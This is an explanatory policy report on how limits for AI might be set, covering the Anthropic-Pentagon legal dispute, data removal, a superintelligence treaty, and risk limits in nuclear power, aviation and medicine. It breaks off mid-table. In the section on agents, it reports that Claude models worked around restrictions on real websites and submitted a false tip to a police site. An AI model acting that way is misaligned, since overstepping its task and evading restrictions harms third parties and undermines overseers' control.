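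Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI was "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). On surveillance, he objected to the state of the law. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Powerful AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

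The department's main argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. Officials also had a practical complaint that, if accurate, would worry any commander. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

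Parnell's statement suggests that the two sides were fairly close on the uses. But it did not address Amodei's concern about surveillance methods that are currently legal, which "all lawful uses" would permit. The department could fairly reply that Congress should close that gap and that a supplier has no mandate to do so. Amodei could respond that Congress had not closed it and that a company may decline to sell.

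Anthropic declined. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing that "we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin soon ruled for the company, pending a full decision (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, 2026). In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. The two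 courts also reached opposite final rulings.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered, besides sabotage | Malicious functions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
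| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The department won, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic had also shown, and the government had not contradicted, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. But Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose another vendor.

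Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the central step in the ruling was the majority's holding that Anthropic is "manipulating" its product when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

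The majority's reading could affect far more than one company, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would do, but courts tend to defer to such findings in wartime. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant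 the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic. The company has estimated its lost business at billions of dollars.

A contractual limit needs a customer who accepts it and some way to check that the customer complies. The Pentagon stopped accepting Anthropic's limits, and Anthropic never had much ability to check compliance. An auditor with a security clearance could have checked it without showing the company any prompts, but that would not have settled who decides which uses are allowed. A limit that only one supplier insists on also does little to prevent the use. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly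 included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

### Removing the capability

A developer can also try to make a model bad at the forbidden task, so that the user's purpose matters less. One way is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), but the previous model had scored 33%.

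The size of that effect depends on the comparison. The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reduced the improvement over the previous model by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48. Moonshot's restricted model is still far better at hacking than the unrestricted model before it.

The likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can work out how a program runs can often work out how to break it, even if it has never read a manual on hacking. Removal may work better for knowledge found in only a few specialised papers, as some knowledge about pathogens is. It also leaves companies with a weaker model for testing their own defences.

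Moonshot had a particular reason to act during training because it planned to release the model's weights. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) records that the weights became public on 4 November and that a month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index. Moonshot cannot monitor the people who now run their own copies, verify who they are or close their accounts.

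Data that a developer leaves out of training is missing from every copy of the model, but a determined user may be able to put it back. Wang and colleagues point out that people can fine-tune an existing model, meaning train it further on new material, without knowing how its developer built it. Leaving data out therefore makes misuse harder but does not rule it out. This is still worthwhile for an open-weight model, since most other safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

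### Forbidding an aim

Some proposals would limit developers' own purposes by forbidding them to try to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be disastrous. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using today's AI.

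A developer's aim is hard to prove. Many AI companies now openly state that they want to build AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task, so a prosecutor could quote them. Under a ban they would stop saying so, and a training run meant to produce superintelligence looks much like one meant to produce a better office assistant.

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, avoids the need to prove a developer's purpose by presuming it. If a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation from the treaty's agency, the development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." Inspectors then need to prove only that the work exceeded a limit and that nobody had authorised it.

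The 14-day rule for embryos works the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more lenient because it lets a government explain a surplus. The draft clause has no such exception, so it would treat a hospital that trained an oversized model to read scans the same as a secret superintelligence project. This is harsh, but it removes an excuse that any violator could otherwise use. A hospital with a good reason could apply for authorisation first.

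The presumption works only as well as the limit behind it. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, but they acknowledge that better algorithms will make models trained within any fixed limit more capable over time. They would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Forbidden research is much harder to detect than a large cluster of chips. Restricting it would also require officials to judge what an experiment is for, which the presumption was supposed to avoid.

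Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement has other drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, might expose secrets during inspections and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will does not exist. They support it because they believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or that safety research will keep pace, has little reason to accept these drawbacks. Several of the proposal's tools, such as tracking where AI chips go, could still be useful for less drastic limits.

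### Agents that exceed their task

Each of these constraints targets the purpose of a person or company. But many models now work as *agents*, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, and an agent can do something nobody intended.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the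 police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

No usage policy or customer check would have prevented this, because the users were Anthropic's own staff and nobody there wanted to mislead the police. A rule for applications would not have covered it either, since no customer had put the model to use. These cases support regulating models as well as applications, though the harm was small.

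*AI red lines*, written by members of a World Economic Forum council, distinguishes rules about *uses*, which limit what people may do with AI, from rules about *behaviours*, which limit what the system may do, whatever anyone asks for. Under a rule about behaviours, for example, an agent must not spy through somebody's webcam, even if that would help with a legitimate request. Authorities usually enforce limits on uses with penalties afterwards, whereas developers can build limits on behaviours into the design and test them before release.

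Companies have begun to make promises of this kind. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of December six companies, including Anthropic, will announce a process for internal controls on their models. One goal is to stop models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways". "Unexpected" is a weak test because it depends on what the developer expected. "Unauthorised" would be firmer because an outsider could compare the agent's logs with its permissions.

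### What makes a red line workable

*Red lines* are limits that nobody may cross for any reason. The World Economic Forum article proposes that a good red line should meet three conditions: the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable, a violation is a severe harm that nearly everyone finds unacceptable, and the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times. The article adds that compliance should require much more engineering than filtering the model's output.

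Few of the candidates meet all of these conditions. A ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction is easy to support, but whether advice counts as useful depends on what the user intends and already knows. Laws on defamation and discrimination differ from country to country, so bans on them are not universal. The ban on superintelligence is not clear enough. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the treaty has to rely on numerical limits instead.

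Anthropic's two limits on military use also do poorly by this standard. It is not obvious how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass", and people disagree about how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, so it is not universal either. A contract could define these terms more precisely, for example by requiring a named officer to approve each target or by forbidding searches of purchased data about people who are not under investigation.

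The clearest candidates on the World Economic Forum list are the bans on an AI system copying itself without permission and on breaking into computer systems. Both are easier to check because they don't mention the user's purpose. An inspector only needs to know what the system did and whether someone with authority allowed it, and a well-kept log can record both.

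## How nuclear power, aviation and other sectors set numerical limits

No engineer can promise that a reactor or an aircraft will never fail, so nuclear and aviation regulators have to decide how often a disaster may happen and turn that decision into numbers that a designer can use. A flat ban is better suited to things that nobody needs to do, such as letting an AI system break into a stranger's computer.

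### Nuclear power

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to spell out how safe it wanted reactors to be. American law required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes the seven years of proposals that followed. The policy the NRC adopted in 1986 starts from the value judgement that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant.

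To make its safety goals measurable, the NRC decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face. For people within a mile of the site, the risk of an early death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in any other accident. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

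The NRC chose 0.1% because it expected that people living near a plant within that limit would have no special reason to worry about it. It added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry wanted 1%, while Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of 1 death a year per 10,000 people and a stricter target of 1 in 100 million for designers.

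An engineer designing a cooling pump cannot apply the NRC's percentage directly. In an appendix to a study of licensing for future reactors, NRC staff used it to derive a limit on how often accidents may occur. A neighbour's yearly risk is the frequency of an accident multiplied by the chance that the accident kills that neighbour. The staff took that chance from a detailed study of the Surry plant in Virginia, using the worst cases, in which the building around the reactor fails and radioactive material escapes unfiltered. They then divided the permitted risk by that chance to get the highest accident frequency that meets the goal.

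| Step | Early deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk, per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% of that risk | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Chance that the worst release kills a given neighbour | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Highest frequency that meets the goal | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Limit after rounding down, per reactor-year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The limit for early deaths applies to a *large early release*, which happens before people nearby can evacuate. The limit for cancer applies to *core damage*, or severe damage to the nuclear fuel, because the staff assumed that in the worst case any core damage would lead to a large release. Designers can check a design against both limits by estimating how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, then adding up how often combinations of failures would damage the core.

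The figure of 1 in 10,000 is older than this derivation. The NRC's advisory committee proposed it in 1980 as a goal for large-scale melting of the fuel. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, arrived at the same number by reasoning that the country should not suffer another accident as serious as Three Mile Island more than once in several decades. The staff's arithmetic therefore shows that the limit is strict enough to meet the health goals, but not that the limit was originally derived from those goals.

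The derivation also depends on data that can change. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) points out that the accident figure dates from the 1970s, when road deaths made up about half of it. By 2022 the yearly risk had risen to 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated its limit using the 2022 figure, reactors would be allowed to pose a 36% higher risk. Cancer deaths have meanwhile fallen to 1.4 in 1,000, and the rate varies between groups. For Asian and Pacific Islander Americans, who have the lowest rate of the groups that the Alliance lists, the cancer limit is about 0.22% of their existing risk, more than twice the intended share.

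The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its numerical safety goals to judge whether its detailed rules on plant design and operation are strict enough. A plant gets its licence by complying with those rules, not by meeting the safety goals, because the NRC decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. Numerical limits matter more when an owner wants to change an existing plant. If the plant's estimated core damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000 per year, the NRC expects the owner to propose only changes that reduce it or leave it the same.

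The goals also leave out some important harms. The NRC excluded sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It has never set a goal for contaminated land, although its staff recognised after Chernobyl that contamination could be a major cost to society. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but it would count as harmless by the NRC's first measure because radiation caused no early deaths. The NRC reconsidered land contamination after Fukushima and decided in 2013 to update its cost-benefit guidance instead of setting a goal.

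The NRC has moved away from a single set of numerical limits for new kinds of reactor. The existing limits assume a large water-cooled reactor like Surry's, which produces 2,441 megawatts of heat. A 5-megawatt microreactor contains far less radioactive material, so damage to its core would threaten far fewer people. In 2024 the commissioners unanimously declined to write the health goals into Part 53, a new set of licensing rules. The NRC issued the final rules in March 2026 after changing a proposal on health objectives, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

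Under Part 53, applicants propose their own "comprehensive risk metrics" and the levels they aim to meet, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). The rule still fixes some numbers. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports a radiation dose limit of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site for accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand. Letting applicants propose the measure makes sense when designs differ so much, but it gives the NRC more to dispute with applicants, and two applicants could choose measures that make their reactors hard to compare.

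### Aviation

Aviation regulators based their limit on the accident record. At the time, large aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's own systems. A new design should therefore have fewer than one such accident per 10 million flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a typical large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 *failure conditions* that could cause a fatal accident, such as losing all control of the rudder, and dividing the total equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

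The figure of 100 is a round number rather than an actual count. It lets engineers work on each system separately, without waiting for results from the others. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the limit as part of a wider scale, set out in its *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Failure condition | Effect on people aboard | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
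| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. If the limit is one in a billion per flight hour, a failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever happening in that fleet. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about nine accidents. The FAA's values come from the Concorde programme, and the agency says they are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since the 1970s because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

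Besides setting a numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. Designers therefore use backups. If two independent channels each have a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is the product of the two, about one in a billion. That figure can be far too low if one event, such as a fire, could destroy both channels, so engineers have to look for shared causes separately.

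The FAA sets a separate limit for hidden faults. In one of its worked examples, a part fails once in 10 million hours, which is catastrophic only if a backup has already failed unnoticed. The backup's fault can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, so there is a 4 in 1,000 chance that it is present. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 in a billion per hour, which is within the limit for catastrophic failures. The design still does not comply, because the FAA also limits the chance of a hidden fault to 1 in 1,000 so that aircraft do not spend much of their lives one failure away from catastrophe.

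The limit also depends on classifying each failure correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of new flight-control software on its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The strictest limit and the ban on single failures therefore did not apply, and one faulty sensor could activate the software. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to require clearer records of failure modes and pilot response times, and the 2024 guidance implements that instruction. The FAA still does not think it feasible to assign a probability to errors by pilots or mechanics.

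### Three bands and a duty to do better

A single limit gives a company no reason to improve once it meets the limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, deals with this by dividing risk into three bands. It developed these bands for nuclear power in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, and later extended them to other industries.

| Band | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public |
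|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

The HSE based the upper limit for workers on the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs of the time, such as mining and deep-sea fishing. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter, because members of the public have the risk imposed on them and get no wages for it. That limit was close to the average risk of dying on British roads in the 1980s. A risk below 1 in a million is small compared with the other risks of daily life, so inspectors don't usually press for further reductions.

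Most decisions concern risks in the middle band. British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal miner killed by a rockfall, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The employer therefore has to pay for a measure even if it costs somewhat more than its benefit is worth.

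Suppose 40 factory workers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by their machines, and a new guard would halve that risk for 20 years. The guard would prevent 40 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.04 deaths on average. British government economists value preventing a death at around £2 million, so the guard is worth about £80,000. The factory must fit it if it costs £60,000, and probably if it costs £150,000, but could refuse if it costs £2 million. Between £150,000 and £2 million the answer is less clear, because the HSE has no fixed multiple for gross disproportion, although it expects a higher one where the risk is higher.

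American nuclear regulation uses the same reasoning, without the bias towards safety. The NRC's 1983 trial policy valued each *person-rem* of radiation avoided (one rem received by one person) at $1,000. The NRC meant this value to apply mainly to plants that missed a safety goal. Its advisers worried that such calculations would dominate decisions that should rest partly on judgement.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

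All of these limits protect individuals. A chemical plant that gives each neighbour a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 meets the HSE's limit whether it has ten neighbours or 10,000, although an explosion would be far worse with 10,000. The NRC's advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the NRC's cancer limit also doesn't account for the number of people at risk.

Regulators can fill the gap with a *societal risk curve*, which shows the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. The simplest curve is proportional, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Regulators who are especially averse to disasters can use a steeper curve. For many years, Dutch planners used a guideline of 0.001 divided by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that killed ten times as many people had to be a hundred times rarer.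 The HSE gives only one point, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. The table extends that point into a proportional curve.

| Deaths, at least | HSE point, extended proportionally | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
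| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The columns differ partly because their numbers serve different purposes. The British figure is the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and companies still have to reduce smaller risks where practicable. The Dutch guideline was closer to a target, which local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons. But the difference in slope reflects a real disagreement about whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one each.

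One argument for a steeper curve is that a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community. But it can lead a regulator to spend money on preventing a rare disaster when the same money would have saved more lives if spent on preventing ordinary accidents. The NRC's advisers proposed a mild version in 1980 that raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that caused 1,000 early deaths would have counted as about 4,000. The NRC did not include this in its final policy.

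### Medicines

Drug regulators compare each medicine's risks with its benefits for a particular group of patients, considering how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist. They set no general limit on how many deaths a medicine may cause, and they may accept a rate of harm in one medicine that they would reject in another.

Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, left the American market in 2005 after a few patients developed a rare brain infection that is often fatal. Early estimates put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. The FDA allowed the drug back in 2006, with strict controls on who could receive it, because it worked well against a disabling disease and many patients wanted it. An early vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, came off the market in 1999 because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 babies. The obstruction was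 usually treatable, but the babies were healthy and few American children died of rotavirus. In countries where the virus killed many thousands of children a year, the same vaccine would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused.

A limit of 1 in 5,000 would have kept the vaccine and banned the drug, the opposite of what happened. Weighing each case separately avoids such results, but it makes decisions slower and harder to predict. Drug regulators use a fixed limit when there is no benefit to weigh. For impurities that may damage DNA, the usual limit for long-term use is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to an extra lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 100,000.

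### Four ways to justify a limit

The NRC justifies its goals by comparing them with existing background risk. People find this easy to understand, and it stops a new technology from making anyone's life noticeably more dangerous. But the permitted fraction of background risk is still a judgement, and the method doesn't limit how many technologies may use it, so a thousand technologies that each added 0.1% would double the risk.

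The aviation limit is based on past performance. It is realistic because manufacturers have already achieved something close to it, and passengers kept flying at the old accident rate. But past performance is little evidence that the old rate was good enough, and a new technology has no record on which to base a limit.

A standard based on the *cost of reduction* demands more of a rich company that can improve safety cheaply, and the company must keep reducing risk even after it has met a fixed limit. Applying the standard requires a price for a human life and a fair estimate of how much each measure would reduce risk. Used alone, it would allow very high risks wherever safety is expensive. The HSE prevents this by not tolerating risks in the top band except in extraordinary circumstances.

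*Consent* works best for medicines, because the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit and can refuse. It partly explains why the HSE allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public. It doesn't help much with a reactor, whose neighbours never individually agreed to it, or with any technology that endangers people who aren't its customers. There, elected governments have to consent on people's behalf, and a minority may reasonably feel that they never agreed.

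### Calculated and observed accident rates

Nuclear risk estimates can be compared with actual accidents, because engineers have calculated core damage rates since the 1970s and some cores have since melted. The NRC's first major study, in 1975, estimated the chance of core damage at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Later studies of American plants mostly gave estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

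The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three cores melted. That is about one major accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted core per 4,000. Including smaller accidents at early reactors would make the rate higher.

If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the NRC's limit, two accidents would be expected in that time, and the chance of three or more would be about 32%. The record is therefore compatible with the limit. If the true rate were 1 in 50,000, as the more favourable studies suggest, the chance of three or more would be under 1%. There is a fair case for excluding Chernobyl, because its design would not have received a licence in the West, but the chance of two or more accidents at 1 in 50,000 is still only about 6%. So the lower estimates were probably too optimistic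 for the world's reactors as a whole, though the evidence is not overwhelming.

The American reactor fleet, the world's largest, has had one major accident in about 5,000 reactor-years over half a century. That record is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one accident in 900 reactor-years to one in 200,000, so it can't by itself confirm or refute the number that the fleet's regulator uses.

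A risk calculation can include only the failures that analysts think of, and human decisions are particularly hard to include. Past nuclear accidents involved the kinds of failure that these calculations tend to miss. At Three Mile Island, operators misread a stuck valve and turned down the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, they had disabled safety systems for a test. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors, so failures that had looked independent happened together.

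Analysts can also calculate quite different accident rates for similar plants, and large differences reflect their assumptions more than the plants themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Watts Bar's calculated accident rate was originally about 13 times Sequoyah's, and recalculation reduced it to twice Sequoyah's.

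The NRC's advisers listed poor data, imperfect physics and incomplete analysis as limits on any risk estimate, but still argued in 1987 that the NRC would make better decisions with the estimates than without them. That seems right when the estimates are used to compare parts of the same plant. If a study finds that half of the risk comes from one cooling pump, replacing the pump is probably worthwhile even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten. But an error that large would make the total almost useless for deciding whether the plant meets a limit.

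### What these sectors have in common

Numerical limits work as well as they do in these sectors because engineers know most of the ways the technology can fail. They can list what happens when a valve sticks or a wing cracks, and estimate how often each occurs from decades of maintenance records. Where engineers lack this knowledge, regulators tend to stop using numbers. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals, and the FAA controls errors in complex software mainly by requiring a disciplined development process, because nobody can test every state the software might enter.

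Designs in these sectors change slowly. An airliner stays in production for decades, so what investigators learn from one aircraft applies to thousands of others, and the regulator must review the design again if it changes significantly. A medicine's molecule never changes, so evidence from a trial still applies to a prescription ten years later. Even a small design change can make the earlier safety record misleading, as it did on the 737 MAX.

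Finally, the harm in these sectors is bounded. The worst air accident killed 583 people, and even after Chernobyl, society could still investigate the accident and modify similar reactors. A regulator can accept a small chance of such events because society can recover from them and correct the limit afterwards. It is much less clear whether AI meets any of these conditions, and if it caused a harm that nobody could recover from, regulators would have no chance to correct a limit they had set wrongly.

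## Compute, capability and risk thresholds for AI

Lawmakers and developers mostly set limits for AI models on things that are easier to measure than risk, because nobody can yet work back from an acceptable level of harm to specific limits on a model. A reactor designer can do this, starting from an acceptable number of deaths and calculating how often a pump may fail.

Compute is easier to measure than capability or risk. One Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks at that speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach it. A developer can work out the total before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it, but the total doesn't show what the model has learned.

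A capability threshold is more closely related to harm than a compute threshold is, but testers need at least a partly trained model to apply it. A risk threshold refers directly to the harm, so applying it requires facts about the world as well as the model, such as how many people want to build a weapon and how well hospitals would cope with an attack.

| | Compute | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
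| Example | More than 10^25 training operations | Real help to a novice building a biological weapon | An extra 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year |
| Earliest useful measurement | Before training | During training | After capability tests |
| Who can check it | Chip suppliers | Testers with access to the model | Outsiders can dispute the guesses but not confirm the result |
| Link to harm | Loose, and weakening | Closer, but leaves out attackers and defences | Direct, if the estimate is right |

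### Using the three together

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security. Capability thresholds would determine whether the developer may go ahead with training or release, and with what safeguards.

Risk thresholds mainly help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator decides how much risk of a given harm is acceptable, maps the ways a model could cause that harm, and looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. American nuclear regulators similarly use their health goals to judge their detailed rules.

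Without this extra step, a company with separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology can't tell whether they allow the same amount of risk, and it may spend most of its safety budget on the smaller problem. Setting the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company that has already built an expensive model to decide that whatever risk it found is tolerable. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that requires a particular safeguard may soon be out of date.

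The main objection to risk thresholds is that risk estimates for AI are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues would therefore let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded a threshold might, for example, have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

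A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to split the estimate among several assessors, which makes it harder for any one person to skew the overall estimate. For example, one assessor could judge how likely an attacker is to obtain a pathogen, and another how likely the attacker is to grow enough of it. The company still chooses the assessors, however.

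Some critics object that a general-purpose model is like electricity, whose suppliers are not responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept the point but think regulators can deal with it by limiting the scope of risk thresholds, which make most sense for large single disasters where no other company is involved between the developer and the harm.

Somebody also has to choose the acceptable level of risk, and limits in other industries vary too widely to settle it. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the British limit for transporting dangerous substances is a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to make this choice, but encourage companies to start experimenting. *Open Problems in Frontier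 AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

### How a compute threshold decays

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

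*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that compute was the best filter available. Larger training runs generally produce more capable models, and a developer that cuts its compute to escape the rules will usually get a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules spare small companies. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had warned that such thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and risk, but thought the change might be gradual.

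How gradual this is depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Earlier research suggested that the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of about three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated a factor of about six. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a much faster rate for developers catching up with an existing model. A commenter objected that some of the models used in the estimate were easy to beat because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

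| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed a year later to match a 10^26 model | Time until 10^25 is enough |
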